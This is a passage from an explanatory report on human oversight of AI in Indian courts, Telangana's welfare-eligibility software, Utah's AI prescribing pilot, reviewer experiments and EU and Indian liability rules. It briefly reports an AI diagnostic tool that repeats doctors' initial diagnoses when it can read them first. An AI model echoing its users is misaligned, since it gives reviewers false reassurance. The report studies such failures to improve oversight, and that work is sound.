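Summaries are riskier when they cover evidence. Like the loan summary that omitted the hospital letter, a summary of testimony could include a witness's identification of the accused but leave out her hesitation under cross-examination, and the judge would reach a verdict without knowing about it. The Supreme Court's committee requires "reasonable care" to verify AI output but, as the Observer points out, gives little guidance on what that means. The responsible officer may also skip verification if they give written reasons.

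The Gujarat court bans AI summaries of testimony and requires an officer who relies on any other summary to read the original document before acting on it. This is much safer, but it loses most of the time a summary saves. That time matters because India has roughly 15 judges per million people, while the Law Commission recommended 50 in 1987. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the ban for testimony but allow summaries of a case's procedural history, which a judge can check against the court's own records.

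Invented citations have reached court decisions, even though legal research appears to be the safest of the three because a judge can look up a cited case. Chandrachud described a trial court in Andhra Pradesh that relied on four Supreme Court judgments that did not exist. The Supreme Court later held that basing a decision on non-existent judgments was misconduct, not merely an error. Chandrachud also described a tribunal that cited real judgments but attributed invented passages to them. He said a casual check will miss such passages, whereas an invented case takes about 30 seconds to catch.

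Kerala requires judges to verify every citation, including those from approved legal databases that use AI. This catches invented citations, but a judge can check the ten precedents that a tool returned and still not know about an eleventh that would have changed the result. Opposing lawyers may supply it, so the risk is greatest when one side has no lawyer.

### Samagra Vedika and the wrong car owner

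Samagra Vedika is software that the Telangana government uses to check who qualifies for welfare. An Al Jazeera investigation, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), used interviews and documents to reconstruct how the software works. Posidex Technologies, a private company, developed the software, and the Hyderabad police first used it in 2016 to build profiles of people of interest. The state tried it in its food subsidy scheme the same year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018.

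The system checks a household in four steps:

1. An official enters a query about a household that has, or wants, a food security card.
2. The software searches as many as 30 government databases for records that seem to belong to the household. Databases record names and addresses differently, so it looks for close matches as well as identical ones, a technique called entity resolution.
3. It compares the matched records with the eligibility rules. The family must earn less than 150,000 rupees a year in rural areas or 200,000 in cities, and must not own a four-wheeled vehicle or a business or have a member in a regular job.
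4. If a close enough match breaks one of the rules, the software marks the household as ineligible.

The result depends on how closely records must match. A strict threshold misses a car owner whose name is spelled differently on two records, while a loose one wrongly lists a poor family as owning somebody else's car. Amnesty International researcher David Nolan told Al Jazeera that governments have an incentive to prefer false matches. They need to find enough fraud to justify the cost of the system, and a stopped benefit counts as a saving whether or not the family was entitled to it.

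Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living, was harmed by this trade-off. The software matched her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. The authorities cancelled the family's card in 2016, left her renewal application undecided for four years, and rejected it in 2021 because of the car. The card had let the family buy up to 12 kilograms of rice for 12 rupees, compared with about 480 rupees at market prices.

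Officially, the software only assisted the officials. The state required them to verify applications physically. They could reject the software's result if they gave reasons and evidence, but could accept it without either. Bee told Al Jazeera that nobody had visited her home, where she lived with 12 relatives in three rooms. A visit might have made an official doubt that the family owned a car.

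Bee had to prove the software wrong. With help from ASEEM, a local non-profit, she found the car's registration number and traced its real owner. Officials accepted that the software had made a mistake, but then refused her because they said the family's income was too high. Al Jazeera found that this was also wrong. In January 2024 she was still waiting for a card. In another case, the authorities rejected Maher Bee's application because of a car, although her family owned none and polio had paralysed her husband's left leg. The High Court of Telangana found her eligible in November 2023, but she could get a card only when the state next issued new ones.

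S. Q. Masood, an activist who works with ASEEM, challenged the cancellation of about 1.9 million cards without a hearing. The High Court dismissed his petition in March 2021 because the pandemic lockdown had ended. On 27 April 2022, two judges of the Supreme Court of India ordered the state of Telangana to carry out field verification of all the cards it had cancelled following central government directives in 2016 (*S Q Masood versus State of Telangana*, 2022). They also told the state's most senior civil servant to explain what field verification, if any, had taken place before the cancellations. *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (Chowdhury, 2022) reports that the judges told the state during the hearing that it could not cancel cards before verifying them.

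By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for verification and processed 205,734, of which it approved 15,471, or 7.5 per cent. If it approved the rest at the same rate, the total would be about 37,000 households. These figures may understate the harm, since people who had died, moved or given up would not have applied, or overstate it, because some families could have become eligible after losing their cards. The judges ordered verification of every cancelled card, but the figures cover only about a quarter of them.

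Samagra Vedika did not cause all the cancellations. The Caravan reported that the state described most of the cards it had cancelled since 2014 as "bogus" or "duplicate", and that linking the food scheme to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, had also gone badly wrong. The government said the software assigned a house or vehicle to the wrong person in under 5 per cent of cases, and that it had corrected most of these errors. That figure and the 7.5 per cent measure different things, so they do not directly contradict each other. But even a 5 per cent error rate would be far too high for a system that can stop a family's food before anyone visits them.

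Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in Telangana's IT department, said that in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. That is a reasonable concern, and software can reduce such discretion. But his claim that the system is "transparent" is hard to accept, because his department refused to release the source code, saying the company had rights over it. Amnesty International (2024) argued that buying such systems from private companies lets everyone who designs and runs them escape accountability, while affected people have little access to a remedy. Telangana later used the same technology to issue new ration cards, according to The South First.

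### Prescribing in Utah

Utah approved a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), in the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review, describes the terms, which limit the system to a short list of topical treatments. Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. A renewal usually continues a treatment that a clinician has already chosen, whereas Nolla's system chooses the treatment itself.

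The role of physicians shrinks as the number of patients grows. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decision afterwards, when the patient may already be using the treatment. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample, and most patients receive a prescription that no human has reviewed. The state approved this move from assistive to determinative use of the AI in advance.

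The early stages may not reveal rare errors. If physicians find no serious error among the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent, because a system with that rate would pass 100 cases without an error about 5 per cent of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). After 500 cases without an error, the equivalent figure is about 0.6 per cent. These calculations assume that physicians notice every error, which is optimistic when they are reading a machine's recommendation.

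Rare errors are harder to catch in the last stage. If one prescription in 1,000 were seriously wrong and physicians checked 20 a week, they would see one such error about every 50 weeks on average. This may be acceptable for acne creams, since most mistakes would mean irritated skin or a treatment that doesn't work, and the patient can often notice and stop. It would be much less acceptable for a drug with dangerous interactions. Sampling only prescriptions would also miss patients whom the system had wrongly turned away.

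### Bans, labels and stages compared

The three approaches control AI at different points, and each leaves a different gap.

| | Indian courts (draft) | Samagra Vedika | Utah pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's role on paper | Assistive only | Assistive, with officials deciding | Determinative, after a trial period |
| Main control | Banned uses, and approval for the rest | Officials' power to depart from the result | A short list of treatments, and physicians' checks |
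| Who can catch a mistake | The judge or officer, then the parties | The official, then the family | A physician at first, then mainly the patient |
| Main gap | Listing and summaries can shape a case | Accepting a wrong result is easier than rejecting it | Rare errors after most checks end |

A ban is the easiest of these controls to enforce, but it covers only the uses its drafters thought to list. It also suits courts better than welfare offices, because courts already have judges, hearings, written reasons and appeals. If a judge relies on a bad summary, a lawyer can point to the missing testimony, but a family told only that its welfare card has been cancelled has no similar chance to identify the error.

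Telangana and Utah differ more in whether they planned for software to make decisions than in how much it decided. Utah expects its system to prescribe without review, so it limited the treatments and required physicians to check the early cases. In Telangana, officials were supposed to decide, so the state could treat their involvement as the safeguard without showing that it worked. The most extensive checking for which figures exist came after the Supreme Court's order, about six years after the food scheme began using the software.

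A trial like Utah's would probably have exposed the problem in Telangana. If 7.5 per cent of cancellations were wrong, officials who visited 100 households before cancelling their cards would have found seven or eight mistakes on average, with less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding none. The true rate across all cancellations may have been lower, since eligible families had more reason to ask for verification. Even at 3 per cent, 100 visits would have found at least one mistake about 95 per cent of the time. The state would still have had to decide that a few hungry families were reason enough to stop the cancellations.

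### Who gets a human decision

Sahdev (2026), in the newspaper column *Supreme Court AI rules*, called it hypocrisy that the Supreme Court's draft protects decisions made by judges but not most other decisions. He agreed that judges should decide bail, but asked why people should have a right to human context in a bail hearing and not when software rejects a small loan, an insurance claim or a job application. He wants a legal "Right to a Human" that would require a person to explain such refusals face to face.

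Some of Sahdev's criticism is unfair to the judges. Their committee wrote rules for courts, and rules for lenders, insurers and welfare departments would normally come from legislators and regulators. The rules would apply in district courts and tribunals as well as the Supreme Court, so he is wrong to suggest that they protect only the elite. He also overstates the ban, since AI could still give advisory output on sentencing.

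Treating courts and welfare differently is still hard to justify. Governments often cite caseloads to defend automation, but the committee insists on a human judge for every case even though Indian courts have about 56.4 million pending. Losing subsidised food can harm a poor family as much as losing many kinds of lawsuit. The better argument for treating courts differently is that judges exercise public power and must give reasons, but officials who cancel a food card also exercise public power.

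Judges have extended some protection beyond their own courtrooms. In August 2026, the Gujarat High Court dealt with a state tax officer who had used AI to draft an order that cited non-existent judgments. According to Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* (2026), the court ordered the state's tax authorities to follow instructions on the use of AI and warned that a breach would be contempt of court. The precedent is useful for officials who write orders, but it would not obviously help someone a matching system has marked ineligible.

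The Supreme Court's 2022 order in the Telangana case is closer to what Sahdev wants because it made the state check facts in the field. The two judges did not mention Samagra Vedika or automated decisions, and treated the problem as cancelling cards without verification. This helped some families but left open whether a state may rely on such software at all, and what it must disclose about it.

Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, argues from the same case that India needs an AI law that binds the government as well as companies, and notes that most of India's recent AI rules target platforms and private firms. The central government may be moving towards legislation. In July 2026 the IT ministry's top civil servant said the time had "probably" come to look at a separate law, a shift from the government's position in December 2025.

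If such a law included Sahdev's right to a human, the wording of that right would matter. Bismillah Bee reached human officials, who admitted that the car was not her husband's. She needed an official with a duty to restore the card once the stated reason for withdrawing it proved false, and a rule that the state must prove a family ineligible before stopping its food.

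## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

An official in Telangana could reject a false match, and a loan officer can reject a wrong recommendation, but only if they notice the mistake. How well human control protects the applicant depends on how many of the system's errors the reviewer catches and how many new ones the reviewer makes.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose firm B's tool recommends a batch of refusals and is wrong about a share e of them. A loan officer reviews them all, catches a share d of the wrong refusals and mistakenly reverses a share f of the right ones. Review leaves fewer wrong decisions than the tool alone only if

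e × d > (1 − e) × f

The left side is the share of all cases that the officer puts right. The right side is the share that the officer spoils.

Suppose the tool recommends 1,000 refusals and 50 of them (5 per cent) are wrong. An officer who reverses 1 per cent of the 950 correct refusals adds 9 or 10 errors. If the officer also catches 40 per cent of the wrong ones, that removes 20 errors and the total falls to about 40. If the officer catches only 10 per cent, that removes 5 errors and the total rises to about 55, more than the bank would have made without the review. At this rate of mistaken reversals, the review reduces errors only if the officer catches more than 19 per cent of the wrong refusals.

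| Tool's error rate | Wrong refusals caught (d) | Right refusals reversed (f) | Errors before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 50 | About 40 |
| 5% | 10% | 1% | 50 | About 55 |
| 5% | 40% | 4% | 50 | 68 |
| 1% | 40% | 1% | 10 | About 16 |

The last row shows what can happen when firm B improves its tool. There are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to wrongly reverse, so an officer who reverses 1 per cent of the right refusals would now have to catch 99 per cent of the wrong ones to break even. If a bank keeps the same reviewers and procedure after an upgrade, review that used to help could become harmful without the bank noticing.

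The formula weights all errors equally, which a bank or regulator may not accept. A family can lose its home because of a wrongful refusal, while a bank loses part of a loan because of a wrongful approval. If a regulator considered a wrongful refusal three times as bad as a wrongful approval, even the officer who catches 10 per cent would be worth having, because 5 wrongful refusals would outweigh the 9 or 10 bad loans.

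### Experiments on reviewers

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people cannot provide the oversight such policies require. He added that the policies "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms" without fixing the underlying problems (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić). He wanted institutional oversight to replace individual oversight as the main safeguard. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better at the task than the AI.

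In a more recent study, *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 online workers to check ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. Participants caught 82 per cent of the errors that involved wrong digits and about 77 per cent of those with a figure from the wrong row or column, but only 31 per cent of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. They also rejected correct suggestions. Only 21 per cent accepted the correct figure for one table, because seeing why it was right required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

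A loan officer would probably notice an income with a missing zero, but might not notice that the tool treats seasonal work as a sign of unreliability. In the example of 1,000 refusals, 5 per cent are wrong and the officer reverses 1 per cent of the right ones. If the officer caught 82 per cent of the errors, the number of wrong decisions would fall from 50 to about 19. At 31 per cent, it would fall only to 44. The second kind of error is also more worrying because the tool would repeat it for every seasonal worker.

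Reviewers who know less than the AI have little chance of correcting it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) gave more than 420 online participants questions on general knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and detecting deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, a small model, answered 69 per cent correctly, while the participants' majority answer was right 50 per cent of the time. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions. Using each side's confidence to choose between the two answers raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone.

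The same researchers then showed participants the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the model's 37.7 per cent. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. Where the AI was wrong, the gain was 5.3 percentage points and not statistically significant. The participants were not specialists, and an experienced credit officer would probably do better on loan files. But AI models have improved since, which leaves fewer errors that only a person would spot.

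Expertise only partly protects reviewers from AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

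In another trial, doctors could choose whether to consult the AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, who diagnosed six written cases in 2025. Half could consult unaltered advice from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. About 70 per cent of the doctors consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors offered the flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

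The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether wrong advice was worse than none. Another experiment suggests that it can be. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated test of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped greatly, but wrong advice made people significantly less accurate than they were without any.

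The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminates. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers and play a lending game, and trained models to predict how well each person would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. The "fair" models ignored both. They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose between applicants in 12 pairs, with advice from a generic model, advice from a fair model, or no AI advice. They told the professionals which kind of model they had, and that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

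The warning did not make people more cautious, as they followed the generic models as often as the fair ones. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With a fair model, they no longer favoured women, but their nationality bias remained. With a generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians. They did not follow either model closely. When the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although following the advice would have earned most of them more money. The researchers therefore attributed the results to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than to automation bias.

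AI assistance can also make reviewers better. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for people who check debt claims before a court rules against a defendant who has not responded. With the tool, reviewers' accuracy on each legal requirement rose by 6 per cent and their reviewing time fell by more than a quarter. They caught more problems without wrongly rejecting more claims. Much of the success is probably because the tool gave citations and reviewers could look up the answers in the documents, such as whether the defendant agreed to the debt. This is a reason to design loan tools that point officers to the relevant page of a bank statement instead of giving them a score.

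All of these experiments simplify the reviewer's job. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most empirical research on oversight consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. A doctor who sees errors in half the cases has more reason to be suspicious than an officer whose tool is right 95 per cent of the time, so some of these trials may overstate how many errors people catch at work. But people may also be more careful when real applicants and a real job are at stake.

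### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. It appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research on the two kinds of error that automation bias produces. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an officer confirms a wrongful refusal. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, such as a forged payslip that the tool accepted.

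According to the same summary, explanations can increase over-reliance, and they reduce it only when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. An officer can quickly check "two missed payments in March and April", but a list of 40 weighted factors is much harder to check and may still make the score look well founded.

Workload makes checking less likely. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues gave some participants a little extra work by requiring them to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants rejected fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Officials in Telangana also had more work if they rejected a result, and fewer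 rejections there meant more families without food.

In that experiment, a bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10 per cent of participants had no consistent effect, though the sum was small and most people could expect not to win it. Attitudes to AI mattered more, as sceptical participants caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct suggestions. An employer could choose reviewers by their attitudes, but staff would soon learn which answers to give on a questionnaire.

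Some reviewers notice an error and let it stand. After the JRC experiment, the researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. Gaube and colleagues list willingness, skill and formal permission among the things an overseer needs to intervene. If an organisation gives someone responsibility for a system without the power to stop it, that person may take the blame for other people's mistakes.

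Reviewers may also lack the information they need to spot an error. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three conditions, which are that the relevant facts are available, that the person notices them, and that the person interprets them correctly. An officer who sees only a score cannot meet the first condition, however careful they are. A case study of lending by HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concludes that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases, and the professionals in the JRC study also thought they were better than AI at judging individual circumstances. That is plausible if the officer can read, for example, an applicant's letter about a hospital stay, but much less so if the officer has only the data that the tool has already processed.

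Which cases officers review matters as much as what each file contains. To save time, a bank might send officers only the applications the tool is unsure about. That works if the tool is less confident when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues found that their model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so such a rule would let many errors through without review. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, also concludes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, although it did not test the reviewers.

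People also lose the ability to check work they no longer do. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of colonoscopy at several medical centres. After doctors began using AI to detect adenomas, growths that can become cancer, they found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of colonoscopies done without AI, down from 28.4 per cent. The study was observational, so differences in patients or effort could explain some of the fall.

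The paper's own contribution is an economic model of why an organisation might let this happen. A better automated checker makes human skill less valuable from day to day, so the organisation spends less on maintaining that skill. In the paper's numerical illustration, an organisation with a very good checker detects 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8 per cent for one with a poor checker. But the first organisation gives its staff no routine practice, and when the checker fails they detect only 21.5 per cent, against 75 per cent at the second. These figures come from assumptions, not from data on real firms. The mechanism would still apply to a bank whose officers have not assessed a loan from scratch in years.

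### Remedies and how far researchers have tested them

An officer could record a decision before seeing the tool's recommendation. Earlier experiments found that this reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. Results were more mixed in a newer trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), in which 70 doctors in the United States diagnosed written cases. With conventional resources they scored 75 per cent. Doctors who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's scored 82 per cent, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85 per cent. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but doctors who saw the AI's answer first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

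This does not refute the case for judging first. The study used the AI's ordinary advice, with no planted errors, and the AI alone did at least as well as the doctors, so doctors who saw its answer early mostly saw a good answer. The order should matter more when the AI is wrong, and reviewers are there to catch those errors.

The trial also exposed a flaw that a bank could easily repeat. When the doctor went first, the AI could read the doctor's answer before giving its own. In a sample of cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the doctor went first and 3 per cent when the AI did. A second opinion that repeats the first gives false reassurance, so if officers decide first, the tool should not have access to their decision until it has produced its own.

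Warnings can help as well. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI worked on six cases, three of them with deliberate errors in ChatGPT's advice. Half the doctors also received a note about ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour. The ratings came from three other AI models. The doctors who received the warnings scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

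The trial cannot separate the effect of the note from that of the traffic light. The result also depends on the other models detecting the error. If all the models were trained on similar lending records and misjudge seasonal workers in the same way, the officer would see a green light next to a wrongful refusal. Too many red lights would also be a problem, because people learn to ignore a system that often gives false alarms.

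Governments mention training more than any other remedy, and the EU's list of reviewer abilities includes awareness of automation bias. The evidence that training is enough is weak. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically, and many still followed bad advice. Because all of them were trained, the trial does not show whether training helped. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review which found that neither training nor instructions had prevented automation bias, even among experts.

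A bank could measure d directly by seeding errors, which means slipping cases with a known mistake into a reviewer's ordinary work. If an officer caught 20 of 50 seeded wrongful refusals, the true catch rate would probably lie between about 26 and 54 per cent, above the example's break-even rate of 19 per cent. Measuring f takes more cases, because an officer who reverses 1 per cent of correct refusals would reverse only about two in 200. The bank would also have to ensure that no seeded case led to a real letter.

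Gan and Gan propose detection tests of this kind to reveal automation bias and lost skill. The medical trials planted errors to measure how reviewers respond, so the method works as a measurement. No published trial seems to have tested whether planting errors regularly also makes reviewers more alert over months of work. It might if reviewers know that some errors are deliberate, but it could also make them suspicious of everything and lead to more false alarms.

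A bank should never judge its officers only by how many errors they catch. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the organisation whose checker has failed can raise its detection rate from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent just by accepting a false alarm rate of 20 per cent instead of 5. In the example of 1,000 refusals, if every false alarm led to a reversal, the total number of errors would rise from about 87 to about 215. It would be better to send flagged files to a colleague for a second look without telling them why.

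Some regulators require regular practice to preserve skill. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts per quarter to keep an active licence, and must otherwise complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Airline pilots need three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. Gan and Gan also cite tests of 126 airline pilots, in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did. A bank could similarly rotate officers between reviewing the tool's recommendations and assessing files without it. None of the trials above tested rotation, so its value for AI review rests on these analogies.

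Other proposals would change the organisation around the reviewer. The JRC concluded from its experiment in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that oversight by individuals was not enough. It recommended clear guidance on when to override an AI, data for reviewers on their own performance and possible biases, and continuous monitoring of outcomes. The professionals had themselves asked for guidance and feedback, but the experiment did not test whether either would have changed their decisions.

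Gaube and colleagues go furthest in treating oversight as a system, which they divide into three layers. In real-time oversight, a person corrects single outputs, as the loan officer does. In systemic oversight, developers or managers look for patterns across many cases and retrain or redesign the system. In compliance oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual duties, for example by ordering the bank to retrain the tool. People can pass problems between layers, so an officer who notices that seasonal workers keep being refused can report the pattern instead of reversing cases one at a time. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, a stricter standard than whether a reviewer is in place.

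The researchers also wrote a template for documenting who monitors what, with which information and which powers. They applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people formally shared the oversight role and that each might leave the work to the other. This shows that the template can find flaws in documented oversight arrangements, but nobody has yet measured whether organisations that use it make fewer errors. The researchers list how to evaluate oversight as an open problem.

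With measured rates, a bank could at least tell when to stop relying on review. If officers caught too few wrongful refusals to break even, more instructions to be careful would probably not fix the procedure. The bank could instead let the tool approve loans by itself and give officers the remaining files without a recommendation, so that they assess each applicant rather than check a result. It would need to mix in some files that the tool would have approved, or officers would soon learn that the tool would have refused every applicant they saw.

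## How duties are divided among developers, deployers and users

A bank that finds its loan officers miss most of the tool's mistakes can change its own procedure, but it cannot retrain firm A's model or rewrite firm B's software. It may not know which company caused the mistakes. Governments have tried several ways of deciding who must find the cause and act on it.

### Who can fix a fault, who sees it and who profits

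Suppose firm A releases a new version of its general model that sometimes drops a digit when it reads payslips in Marathi. A monthly income of 45,000 rupees becomes 4,500, and firm B's tool recommends refusing the loan. Only firm A can retrain the model. Firm B could work around the fault by comparing each payslip with the deposits on the applicant's bank statement, but it has no reason to until somebody reports a problem. The loan officer could spot the error by opening the payslip. The applicant knows what she earns and would spot it at once, but she receives only a refusal letter. Firm A charges for each document, firm B collects a licence fee and the bank saves staff time.

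*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, an academic article on how that law allocates duties, distinguishes model providers, fine-tuners (who train an existing model further on their own data), integrators and deployers. It builds on four principles: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Each is reasonable, but they point to different companies in the payslip example. Firm A controls the model and probably has the most engineers. The bank and firm B could more easily foresee that borrowers would submit payslips in Marathi, because firm A may not know that anyone uses its model for loans. The bank probably benefits most, since it earns the interest. A government has to decide which principle matters most, or hold one company responsible for everything and let it pursue claims against the others.

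### India's three criteria

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* set criteria for assigning responsibility rather than listing duties. A company's responsibility should depend on its function, the risk of harm, and the due diligence (care) expected of it. Examples of the resulting obligations include transparency reports, complaints procedures, audits, content removal and legal assistance. Some of these suit online platforms better than lenders. For example, content removal would not remedy a wrongly refused loan.

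The criteria work well when companies change roles. If the bank retrains firm B's tool on its own lending records, the bank's responsibility grows along with its function, and nobody has to decide whether it has formally become a developer.

The wording is less helpful when something goes wrong. In the fifth sutra, due diligence means conditions imposed on a company in advance, but in the passage on liability it means the degree of care the company took, judged after the harm. The meaning of risk also changes, from "risk of harm" in the sutra to the level of risk "anticipated" in the later passage. A company that never tested its tool on Marathi payslips anticipated no problem with them, so under a literal reading it would benefit from not testing. A regulator could avoid this by asking what a careful company would have anticipated. The committee also gives no guidance on cases where the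 criteria conflict, for example when the company with the most important function was also the most careful.

Sinha (2025, *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*) called the Guidelines "conspicuously light on accountability and liability questions". The committee listed clear liability rules for the whole value chain among its short-term actions, but the government has not yet produced them. On 8 October 2026, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on a new AI law within a month. It should ask how to determine responsibility for AI harm (Hindustan Times, *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach*). The ministry then postponed the paper to cover new developments in advanced models and encryption. In early December, officials would not give a release date, but one said the paper would set out general principles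 and leave the details to sector regulators (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*).

### Separate lists in the EU

The EU's AI Act lists the duties of each role. Under the Act, the loan tool is a high-risk system and firm B is its provider. Firm B must manage risks, check its training data, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and write instructions for use. Before selling the tool, it must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the tool meets the Act's requirements. Afterwards, it must monitor the tool and report serious incidents.

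The bank, as deployer, must follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the tool, monitor how it performs, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious problems. It must also tell applicants that it uses the tool. Firm A, as the maker of a general-purpose model, has lighter duties, including giving documentation to companies that build on it. These obligations also apply to providers outside the EU that sell there, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

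The Act is binding law, but most of these duties do not apply yet. The legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the July 2026 amendments set fixed start dates for the high-risk rules, whereas the Commission had proposed linking them to the readiness of supporting measures. The date for stand-alone systems such as the loan tool is 2 December 2027 (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*).

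### When a deployer becomes a provider

Fixed lists would be easy to escape if a bank could rebuild a tool and still owe only a deployer's duties. Article 25 closes this gap. Under the current text, in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer or any other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system, as the bank would if it offered the tool to smaller lenders under its own brand. The companies can allocate the duties differently by contract.
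- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk. Retraining the tool on the bank's lending records could qualify if firm B's conformity assessment did not foresee it.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A bank that bought a general office assistant and set it up to rank loan applicants would do this.

Firm B would then stop being the provider of that system, but it would still have to help the bank. The 2026 amendments specify that firm B must, where relevant, supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the bank targeted access for testing and validation.

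An exception could weaken this duty considerably. A company owes no such help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The exception could not protect firm B, whose tool was high-risk from the start, but it could protect the maker of the office assistant if the maker added one sentence to its terms of service. The bank would then have all of a provider's duties and no right under this provision to the information it needs. This is fair if the bank ignored the maker's warning, but less fair if every maker of general-purpose systems adds the sentence by default while its sales staff try to sell to banks.

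It is also hard to say which changes are substantial. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), Schnurr (2026) considers a retailer that buys a tool to rank outside applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses the tool to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the retailer has probably become a provider. Schnurr finds the answer less clear if the retailer only extends the tool to all job roles, retrains it on the past year's applications, or lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings. The bank might do any of these with firm B's tool, and changing the cut-off score could affect more applicants than new software would.

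Changes to the tool are judged against its conformity assessment, so firm B's choices before the sale affect whether the bank later becomes a provider. If firm B assesses the tool for many kinds of loan and a range of cut-off scores, the bank can adjust these without becoming a provider. If firm B assesses only salaried borrowers at one cut-off, its own costs are lower, but the bank is more likely to become a provider by accident. A careful bank would therefore read the assessment before comparing prices.

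### Roles in Japan and South Korea

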